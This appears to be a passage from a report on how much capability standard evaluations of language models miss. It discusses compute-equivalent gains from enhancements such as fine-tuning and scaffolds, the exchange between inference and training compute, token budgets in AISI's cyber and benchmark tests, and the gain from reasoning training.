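The lower estimate depends on a line through just two model sizes, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and treats the ratio of sizes as the ratio of training compute. This is correct only if both models were trained on the same number of tokens, which Davidson and colleagues inferred from the developer's earlier papers. In that case, the larger model had less than a third as much data per parameter as the smaller one, so at most one of them was compute-optimal. If the developer instead increased the data in proportion to model size, training compute grew with the square of the size, and the range of 1.2 to 2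 becomes 1.4 to 4.

Lifland and colleagues settled on about 3 for an average task, and said it was debatable which set of results was more relevant. Anything from about 1.2 to 9 is defensible for this one technique, depending on the task. It therefore matters a lot to a tester whether the dangerous capability is more like solving a word problem or recalling a fact.

### Errors that push the figures up or down

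Like PaLM 540B, the largest GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size, so it was weaker than its training compute would suggest. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is 1.7 tokens per parameter for the largest model and about 45 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. This affects much of the table, because the estimates for few-shot prompting, the answer verifier, WebGPT and InstructGPT all use the largest GPT-3 as the model to beat, which makes the CEG too high. A small model trained on more data than the optimum makes the CEG too low, because it used more compute than it needed to reach its score. In comparisons such as PaLM 8B against PaLM 540B, both errors are present and partly cancel.

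**Different model families.** If the two models in a comparison also differ in architecture or training data, some of the gap in their scores comes from those differences rather than the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues say this applies to two of their 13 estimates, Toolformer and Orca. To make Orca, researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Orca roughly matched ChatGPT. ChatGPT's training compute was unknown, so the survey guessed that it was 4 to 24 times Orca's and took the midpoint, 10, as the CEG. The LATS estimate arguably has the same problem, since OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ.

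Researchers choose tasks that suit their method, and they are more likely to include a larger plain model for comparison when the method beats it. Without such a model, the CEG often can't be calculated, so the available estimates are biased upward. The survey adds to this bias by keeping the highest ratio on each benchmark.

Lifland and colleagues looked at more tasks for few-shot prompting and found a CEG above 200 in two cases and between 1 and 2 in six. They tried to correct for the choice of benchmarks by guessing what each enhancement would be worth on an average task. For WebGPT, they started with a CEG of about 20 on question answering and applied that gain to two of their five main groups of tasks, which gave 8. They put Toolformer at 7 and InstructGPT at 30, but doubled LATS from 10 to 20. They describe these adjustments as ad hoc.

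A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can be high because plain models improve slowly on a benchmark with more training, as with Minerva on MATH. Majority voting multiplied Minerva's CEG by about 700 on MATH, but raised it only from 5 to 6 on GSM8k. Lifland and colleagues calculated its value on five sets of maths and science questions, using two other Google models as the baseline, and got 1.4 to 2.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, which covers experiments at 48 training budgets, helps explain why plain models improve so much faster on some benchmarks than on others. A benchmark's accuracy is an average over questions, each with its own relation to compute, so the trend depends heavily on which questions the benchmark contains. Replacing a third of the questions with harder ones could change an enhancement's CEG even if the enhancement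 and the models stayed the same.

**Tasks that are impossible without the tool.** A language model that only produces text can't book a flight or run a chemistry experiment, however much compute was used to train it. In an example from Lifland and colleagues, a future GPT-6 without internet access would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with access at tasks that require acting on the internet. Such tasks have no baseline curve, so they have no CEG. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for most of the scaffolds they reviewed, including an agent that planned and carried out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment. They could give one for LATS because plain models can also do the short programming problems in HumanEval.

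This gap in the table matters for safety because many dangerous capabilities involve long tasks with tools, and the survey has almost no numbers for the enhancements that make those tasks possible. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another, which would give a baseline above zero, but they found little such data in 2023.

### Gains that change with the model

Even an accurate CEG applies only to models like the one it was measured on. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger PaLM models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. On most of Lanham and colleagues' question sets, however, the benefit of chain-of-thought did not noticeably increase between 52 and 175 billion parameters. Lifland and colleagues also report that OpenAI said GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does. There is no general rule for adjusting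 the 2023 figures for a larger model, and even the direction of the adjustment may depend on the technique.

Controlled experiments on this question exist for pre-training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM architecture. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolating these results gives a factor of about 77 at the training budgets of 2017 and, for an early form of the Transformer, about 350 at those of 2023. Most smaller changes, such as a different way of normalising the values inside the network, were worth less than a factor of 2, and the value of the smaller changes as a group hardly changed with scale.

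These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the larger factors depend on long extrapolations. The study also covers methods only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and scaffolds, whose effects might also depend on scale, according to the study. For post-training enhancements, it shows only that a gain can be modest in a small model and very large in a big one. A researcher who tests a new enhancement on a small model could miss the larger gain.

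The same paper shows how the choice of baseline can create or remove a trend. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Using GPT-3, from 2020, as the baseline for elicitation gaps causes a similar problem, because an enhancement may greatly improve that model and add nothing to a 2026 model.

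A figure is easier to interpret if it comes with its reference level. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They give the number only for that level of performance and add that a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and dependence on scale.

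Properties of the base model other than its size also matter. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied eighteen post-training runs on two base models, both with 1.5 billion parameters, using up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Separate runs on the same base model improved largely the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation in gains between the two base models was only 0.25. Facts known before the training, such as how often the base model or a larger model solved a problem, explained at most 30 per cent of the explainable variation in gains. Both models are small and the problems are all maths, so the result may not hold for larger models or other subjects. Still, if two models of the same size improve on such different problems, a tester should be cautious about applying a gain measured on one developer's model to another's.

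### Whether noisy estimates are still useful

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these objections and say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate. They reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative when taken together. Researchers could also run experiments to identify the cases where the CEG is most misleading, such as benchmarks where extra training barely helps, and then correct or exclude them.

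The reply is a good defence of the survey's general claim. Some enhancements, including different tools, prompts and kinds of fine-tuning, gave a small model the score of one trained with ten or more times the compute, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The claim also holds under more sceptical estimates. For the twelve enhancements that both documents quantify, the average-task guesses of Lifland and colleagues range from 2 to 30, with a median between 7 and 8. However, these guesses are based largely on the same published results, so they are not independent confirmation.

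The reply is weaker for a typical value, because averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. Several of these errors raise the result: the large GPT-3 and PaLM models were undertrained, researchers chose favourable benchmarks, and the survey kept the highest ratio. The limited range of model sizes lowers some figures by an unknown amount. The record is also short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the post-training enhancements studied date from 2022 and 2023.

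Lifland and colleagues set out to extend the survey but came to doubt the CEG as a unit. They think it has some value for small changes, when the enhanced model is close to models that somebody has trained, but find it poorly defined over longer periods. If developers gave a plain model a thousand times more compute, they would presumably change the training method too, and it is unclear which changes the definition allows. If it allows none, the plain model wastes much of the compute and the CEG becomes very high. They tentatively recommend that researchers work mostly with raw performance trends and run experiments that vary the enhancements while keeping the base model fixed.

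The two positions are partly compatible. Raw scores are better for forecasting a particular capability, because the tester can see how close the model is to the level of concern. They are less useful for comparing enhancements tested on different benchmarks, or for a policy that must cover many capabilities.

### Attainable scores at a given training compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses raw benchmark scores to estimate the score a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute used for pre-training. It combines about 5,000 existing model evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models released from 2022 to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, so about 2 per cent of models should exceed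 the curve.

The paper avoids using the single best score because outliers can be extreme. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, scored 83 per cent on BBH and 48 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. The next best versions of the same base model scored 36 and 8 per cent. A CEG calculated from the top version would have been very large. The paper mentions overfitting to the benchmark and leaked answers as possible causes, but does not establish the cause.

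The table shows the scores attainable by models with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pre-training and how much post-training improves on official pre-trained models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Large |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest MATH problems | 54% | Large |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Small |
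| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Small |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Small |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Small |

Post-training gains were uneven across benchmarks, as the 2023 survey found for InstructGPT, but this result covers far more models. On the four benchmarks with small gains, the attainable score at a given compute also stayed nearly constant from one period to the next. The share of later models that scored below a curve fitted to earlier ones was within two percentage points of the predicted share. On the hardest maths problems, the curve kept moving up. Among recent releases, it rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute, with little sign of general improvement among those with less. This is some evidence that the gains from post-training itself depend on scale, though only on one benchmark.

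The paper also estimates that, for models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 3 to 94 per cent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models in the data. The comparison holds the number of parameters fixed but not the training data, so better post-training accounts for only part of the increase.

The study also found that among models without post-training, the usual baseline, those with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less. The attainable score after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. When the baseline curve goes up and down, one score can correspond to several amounts of compute, so the CEG has no single value.

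A tester could use these curves to check a result. If a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of pre-training scores 40 per cent on the hardest MATH problems, it is 14 points below what the best post-trained models have reached with that compute. Some of the shortfall may come from a weaker base model, which better elicitation would not fix. Zhang and colleagues ran their new evaluations through the same pipeline that a public leaderboard had used, so the scores show little of what a custom scaffold or a much larger inference budget might add. They also warn that a new kind of training could raise the attainable scores.

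### Which of the 2023 gains still count

An enhancement contributes to the elicitation gap only if the tested model lacks it. InstructGPT added instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences to GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues observe that deployed systems are now almost always post-trained. A released chat model therefore already includes that gain, and applying a factor of 130 or 3,900 to it would count the gain twice. Reasoning models likewise already include the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Developers can also include cleaned maths and science text in the main training data, so Minerva's advantage over PaLM is weak evidence of what a new model still has to gain.

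Tools are a partial exception. Many current models can already call a search engine or run code, so testers no longer need the fine-tuning that Toolformer and WebGPT used. But a model tested without access to these tools may still have a large gap.

Generating many answers, building a scaffold or fine-tuning for a narrow task can also still improve performance, because each needs work or compute that a tester may not have spent. The gains in 2026 may differ in size from the 2023 estimates. A model that already checks its own reasoning probably gains less from a verifier than GPT-3 did, while a model that can work for hours may gain more from a good scaffold.

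Someone who downloads a base model is in a position closer to that of users in 2020. Instruction tuning is still an enhancement for them, and a test of the base model alone would miss its effect.

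## Spending more inference compute in place of training compute

Several techniques in the 2023 survey raise a score by using more compute on each task, so in effect they replace some training with inference. A tester who already has a good prompt and a working scaffold can often get a higher score from the same model by running more attempts or longer ones. If researchers know how much extra inference raises scores as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, they can estimate how much capability a test with a small inference budget missed.

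### How extra inference raises a score

The simplest method is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the same problem many times. If it succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87 per cent. Because the problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of harder problems.

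Someone still has to find the correct answer among the attempts, so researchers use two kinds of score. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, which is realistic when answers are easy to check, as when automatic tests can check a program. In n@k, the system picks *n* of its *k* attempts to submit, and only those count.

A model can also use more compute within a single attempt. Longer reasoning lets it work in smaller steps, check results and drop approaches that aren't working. An agent's token budget usually covers everything it reads and writes during the task, so with a larger budget it can run more commands and recover from more mistakes. Evaluators call lengthening one attempt serial scaling and making many separate attempts parallel scaling.

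### Curves of equal capability

To compare inference with training, researchers plot inference compute per task against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, and join the combinations that give the same score. The slope of this curve is the exchange rate, which is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that make up for one order of magnitude of training compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds nine points and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds six, the rate is 9/6, or 1.5. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then need about 32 times the inference compute to reach the same score.

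Inference compute can replace training compute at this rate only over part of the curve. Beyond some point, more inference compute no longer reduces the training compute needed, and the curve runs parallel to the inference axis. At the other end, more training compute cannot make up for any further cut in inference compute. The curve is therefore roughly L-shaped, and trading one for the other is useful around the bend.

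Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, fitted such curves to published results and to game-playing agents that they tested themselves. They give three rules of thumb for adding inference:

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1 to 2 orders | about 1 order |
| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 2 to 3 orders | about 2 orders |
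| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 5 to 6 orders | 3 to 4 orders |

The philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. This is the first rule stated the other way round, and Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson for it, so it is not an independent measurement.

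The rules summarise different cases. For the board game Hex, the researchers varied how many positions an agent searched before each move. For weak agents, a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search replaced one order of training compute. For strong agents, 1.1 orders of search replaced 1.6 of training, but search could no longer replace training as play became perfect. On programming contests with a limit of ten submissions per problem, inference could replace at most one order of training compute, which took about 1.45 orders of inference compute. With unlimited submissions, according to the fitted curve, six orders of inference could replace four of training near perfect accuracy.

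Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in that last result because they extrapolated over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of maths problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. They expect combinations of techniques to save two or three orders of magnitude of training compute on most tasks. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also limits the exchange of inference compute for training compute to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude.

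### The rate implied by older results

The CEGs and inference multiples that Davidson and colleagues collected provide a rough check. The clearest case is AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs for a contest problem, discards those that fail the example tests and submits up to ten of the rest. A model with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so generating 1,000 times as many candidates was worth at least a 100-fold increase in training compute.

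The same division can be done for the answer verifier on maths problems and for the LATS scaffold on HumanEval:

| Method | Inference multiple | CEG | Orders of inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, 1,000 times the samples | 1,000 | above 100 | at most 1.5 |
| Verifier that rates 100 answers | 200 | above 26 | at most 1.6 |
| LATS on HumanEval | 80 or 168 | above 10 | at most 1.9 or 2.2 |

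The last column gives upper limits because each CEG is a lower bound. If the extra samples were actually worth 300 times the training compute, replacing each order of magnitude of training compute would have taken less inference compute than the table shows. These limits depend on the accuracy of the CEG estimates.

Substituting inference compute for training compute can be much less efficient on other tasks. On GSM8k, majority voting used at least 16 times the inference compute to raise Minerva's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from 5 to 6. At that rate, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute would take about 15 orders of magnitude more inference compute, far beyond the range over which the substitution works.

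These rates are also measured differently from those of Villalobos and Atkinson. The table compares a model's enlarged inference budget with its own original budget, whereas they compare the smaller model's inference compute with that of the larger model it replaces. Their method gives a lower rate because the smaller model uses less compute per sample. In the AlphaCode comparison, the larger model used about 31 times as much compute per sample, so the smaller model's total compute per problem was only about 33 times the larger model's. Counted this way, the rate is at most 0.75 instead of 1.5.

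A tester with one fixed model needs to know how much inference compute must increase over what that model originally used. Villalobos and Atkinson observe that the compute for one inference is close to the square root of the training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute should then need about a third as much compute per inference, so measuring from the smaller model's usage adds half an order of magnitude to their rule. Matching a model with ten times the training compute would therefore take about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute than the tester's model originally used. The difference between the two baselines is larger in their AlphaCode example, where the increase is 1.5 orders of magnitude relative to the bigger model and 3 relative to the small model before it was enhanced.

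### An estimate from reasoning models

The models behind these figures date from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses public test results that include reasoning models. It examines Ord's concern, raised in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) and elsewhere, that rules based on training compute may become less useful if inference drives performance.

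Ruiloba Portilla grouped results on four benchmarks by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 per cent, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

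His token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4 (a factor of 25). In his appendix, he attributes the 1.4 to the same comparison at the same score, so it is not a separate calculation. He may have misread a factor of 14 as 1.4 orders, or the two groups may have been less than a full order apart in training compute, since he used bands half an order wide. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders that he cites from Villalobos and Atkinson, but the discrepancy grows as more training compute is replaced. To replace three orders of training compute, a model would need about 3,000 times the tokens if each order takes a factor of 14.4, and about 16,000 times if each takes a factor of 25.

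The agreement with the 2023 rule is also weaker than it looks, because he counted tokens rather than operations, and a smaller model usually uses fewer operations per token. If his models differed in size as compute-optimal models do, 14.4 times the tokens would be only about 4.6 times the compute, or two thirds of an order of magnitude. But developers now often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, so this correction is unreliable without the models' sizes.

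His comparison has other weaknesses. The groups contain models from different developers and dates, so the models with more training compute may also have had better training methods. Training compute is only estimated for most closed models, and Ruiloba Portilla says the errors are large enough to affect the rate. A second benchmark, on reasoning over long documents, gives a rate of about one order of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute, but with even coarser groups.

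Scores levelled off as token use grew, in models from every release period he examined. Later models scored higher at a given number of tokens, and on most benchmarks the best-scoring model used more tokens than its predecessors. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. This is evidence against the idea that inference compute can replace training compute without limit within a single run, but he did not study repeated sampling, which can keep raising scores after a single run has stopped improving.

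He also compared two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference substitutes for training best on harder, longer tasks. The SciCode result conflicts with this, because the smaller model falls further behind when both token budgets grow by the same proportion.

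### Tests with much larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has since measured the effect of larger budgets directly. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

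Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. A single run at the full 50 million cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because testers run many tasks several times each.

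A larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models were all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also reused data from two cyber evaluations with a partly different set of models. One was a collection of 71 short hacking exercises, and the other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack.

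All six models worked in the same simple scaffold, a version of ReAct. When the text grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run stopped early if the model kept repeating itself. The researchers ran every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times without.

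The table compares each benchmark's typical published budget with the one in the study. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
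| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because their typical budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks when the budget instead rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A tester therefore needs to know the original budget to estimate how much a larger one would add.

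Neither AISI study converts its gains into training compute. That would require scores from comparable models at several levels of training compute, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how much they used. The best-controlled recent evidence shows that inference budgets matter a great deal on some tasks, but it gives no new estimate of how much training compute they can replace.

### Scores that are still rising

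If a model's score is still rising when it reaches its token limit, the final score is a lower bound on what it can do, and the model would probably have solved some of the remaining tasks with more tokens. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that using more inference compute in this particular way no longer raises the score.

The larger study checked for this by measuring how much each score rose over the last doubling of the token budget. It counted a score as level if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in the budget. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short hacking exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens.

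In a July 2026 note, METR treats the score as a function of the resources used, which can be measured in tokens, money or time. If the score levels off early, the score at one reasonable budget is almost all a reader needs. If it keeps rising, METR says testers need a measure that takes the budget into account, such as how quickly the score is still rising or the smallest budget that reaches a chosen score. An exchange rate compares two models at equal performance, so it requires the second measure.

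METR also warns that the curve can differ depending on whether testers record progress at each point in one long run or start a separate run for each budget. An agent that knows it has a small budget may choose a quicker method, so the early part of a long run can underestimate what the agent would achieve with a small budget. METR notes that nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has applied the argument to safety. In his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety. He proposed that developers report curves of performance against compute and update their preparedness frameworks, the documents that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute. He also discussed an essay on the subject in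 June 2026 on the No Priors podcast, in the episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*.

What counts as a realistic inference budget depends on who might misuse the model and how much a success is worth to them. It also changes over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though his alternative calculations range from 27 to 32,000. A capability that only a government could afford to reach at the time of the test may be affordable for a small company two years later.

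### Why newer models gain more from a larger budget

Evaluators once had good reason to use small token budgets. Older models tended to lose track of their work, fail to recover from errors and plan badly over long tasks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular found that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the strongest models on its short hacking exercises, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Testing with a fixed small budget therefore understates both how capable the newest model is and how fast models are improving.

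One reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking exercises and METR's software tasks, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Running out of tokens on a ten-hour task doesn't lower the score of an older model that would have failed anyway, but it does lower the score of a newer model that was on track to finish.

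The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates spending more on the same task from spending the extra tokens that a longer task needs anyway. An agent writing a large program must use at least as many tokens as the program contains. If the budget is smaller than that, the tester has interrupted the model before it could finish, and no amount of additional training would have made the work fit. Part of the rise from 2 to 14 hours probably comes from giving the model enough tokens to finish longer tasks, so it would be wrong to convert the whole rise into training compute.

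In the larger study, newer models mainly improved by solving harder tasks and by succeeding more consistently. On tasks they could solve, they used fewer tokens in only four of the six benchmarks analysed. Splitting the same total budget among ten separate runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The older exchange rates come largely from repeated sampling, so they may be a poor guide to a model that can make good use of a single long run.

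### Where the exchange fails

A model that never learned a fact usually cannot recover it by thinking for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that require specific factual knowledge from their general rule, and also some narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. The flat curves on HealthBench may be an example, but the AISI researchers say that the scaffold or the automated grading could also explain them. The models had no tools on that benchmark. A model with web search can use extra tokens to find the facts it lacks.

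The exchange rate between inference and training compute is meaningful only for scores that the smaller model can reach at some inference budget. If the smaller model's score levels off at 60 per cent and the larger model scores 70 per cent, more inference compute can't close the gap. Longer runs can even make results worse. On HealthBench, models in the AISI study often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In most periods Ruiloba Portilla examined, the model that used the most tokens did not have the highest score.

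Repeated sampling helps less when the system cannot recognise a correct answer. METR quotes *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study in which the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing over four orders of magnitude of samples. Without an automatic check, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model stopped improving results beyond several hundred samples, even though a correct answer was often among them.

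In AISI's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. The 9-point gain overstates the benefit to a user with no answer key, because AISI gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, while the user would have to choose one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

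Attempts must also be easy to repeat. A program can fail a test a thousand times without harm, whereas a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and days of work. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to be both easy to check and easy to retry, but they named hacking as a possible exception. An attacker can often see at once whether an exploit has worked, and can try again on a copy of the target software without losing anything.

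## The gain from training models to reason

Newer models make better use of long runs partly because developers have trained them to reason at length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that this training improved the first such models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, at least on tests of maths and science. Even a careful tester could not have obtained this gain in 2023, because the method became public only in late 2024.

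### How the training works

Developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with one correct result or a program that must pass a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model's only instruction was to write its reasoning before its answer. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

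The training algorithm then compares each attempt's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The method adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, *A* is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

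Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were presumably right more often, so training made them more common. Both score and answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens.

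### A tenfold gain on maths and science

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, August 2025) fits a sigmoid relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute. It then pairs each reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it probably came from, and uses the curve to calculate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

Ho and Berg mainly compare GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 at its high setting scored 77 per cent, according to a post by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter. Ho and Berg put the compute-equivalent gain at about 9. They repeated the calculation for other OpenAI reasoning models, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for two other benchmarks: the hardest MATH problems and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version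 of the AIME competition. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

Reasoning training helped much less on some other tests. On GeoBench, which asks models to guess where a photograph was taken, reasoning models scored barely above the trend for non-reasoning models, and the same was true on a benchmark of creative fiction. The CEG on such tests is probably close to 1. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks where they had both kinds of model, and an improvement of more than five points on most of the others.

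They suspect that developers find it harder to reward good fiction than correct arithmetic, and that GeoBench depends on how well a model handles images. But reasoning models do better on another test that uses images, and on one that asks for open-ended creative answers. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so counting the benchmarks where reasoning training helps probably overstates how widely it helps in ordinary work.

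The central estimate could be wrong in either direction. Each reasoning model is newer than the non-reasoning model it is paired with, so any other improvement the developer made in between counts towards the gain. The pairs are also guesses. For example, o3 may come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training.

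The fitted curve, on the other hand, probably makes the CEG too low. OpenAI learned to train more efficiently as its models grew, and the curve includes that progress in the effect of compute. This makes extra compute look more useful than it is, so a plain model seems to need less of it to catch up.

Scores near the top of the scale add more uncertainty. On the hardest MATH problems, o1 scored 95 per cent, and at that level a change of a point or two makes a large difference to the estimate of equivalent training compute.

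Ho and Berg could use models from only two developers. They had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini, and too few DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok models to fit a curve. DeepSeek's V3 would have been a poor non-reasoning baseline anyway, because it was trained partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

### What an earlier tester could have found

The version of GPT-4o released in May 2024 scored about 49 per cent on GPQA Diamond. A tester could have asked it to reason step by step or taken the most common of many answers. The next 28 points probably required a training method that OpenAI had not yet announced and access to weights that it had not released. This part of the elicitation gap was of the later kind, which a tester can only forecast.

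On some tasks, a tester in 2023 who could check answers might have found much of this capability by repeated sampling. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models' performance on maths, coding and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The paper concludes that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning.

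Later results are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen and Gemma models, each with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, training again raised the score on one attempt and lowered it on 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solves, training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024. The trained model could therefore solve some problems that the base model would miss even in 1,024 attempts.

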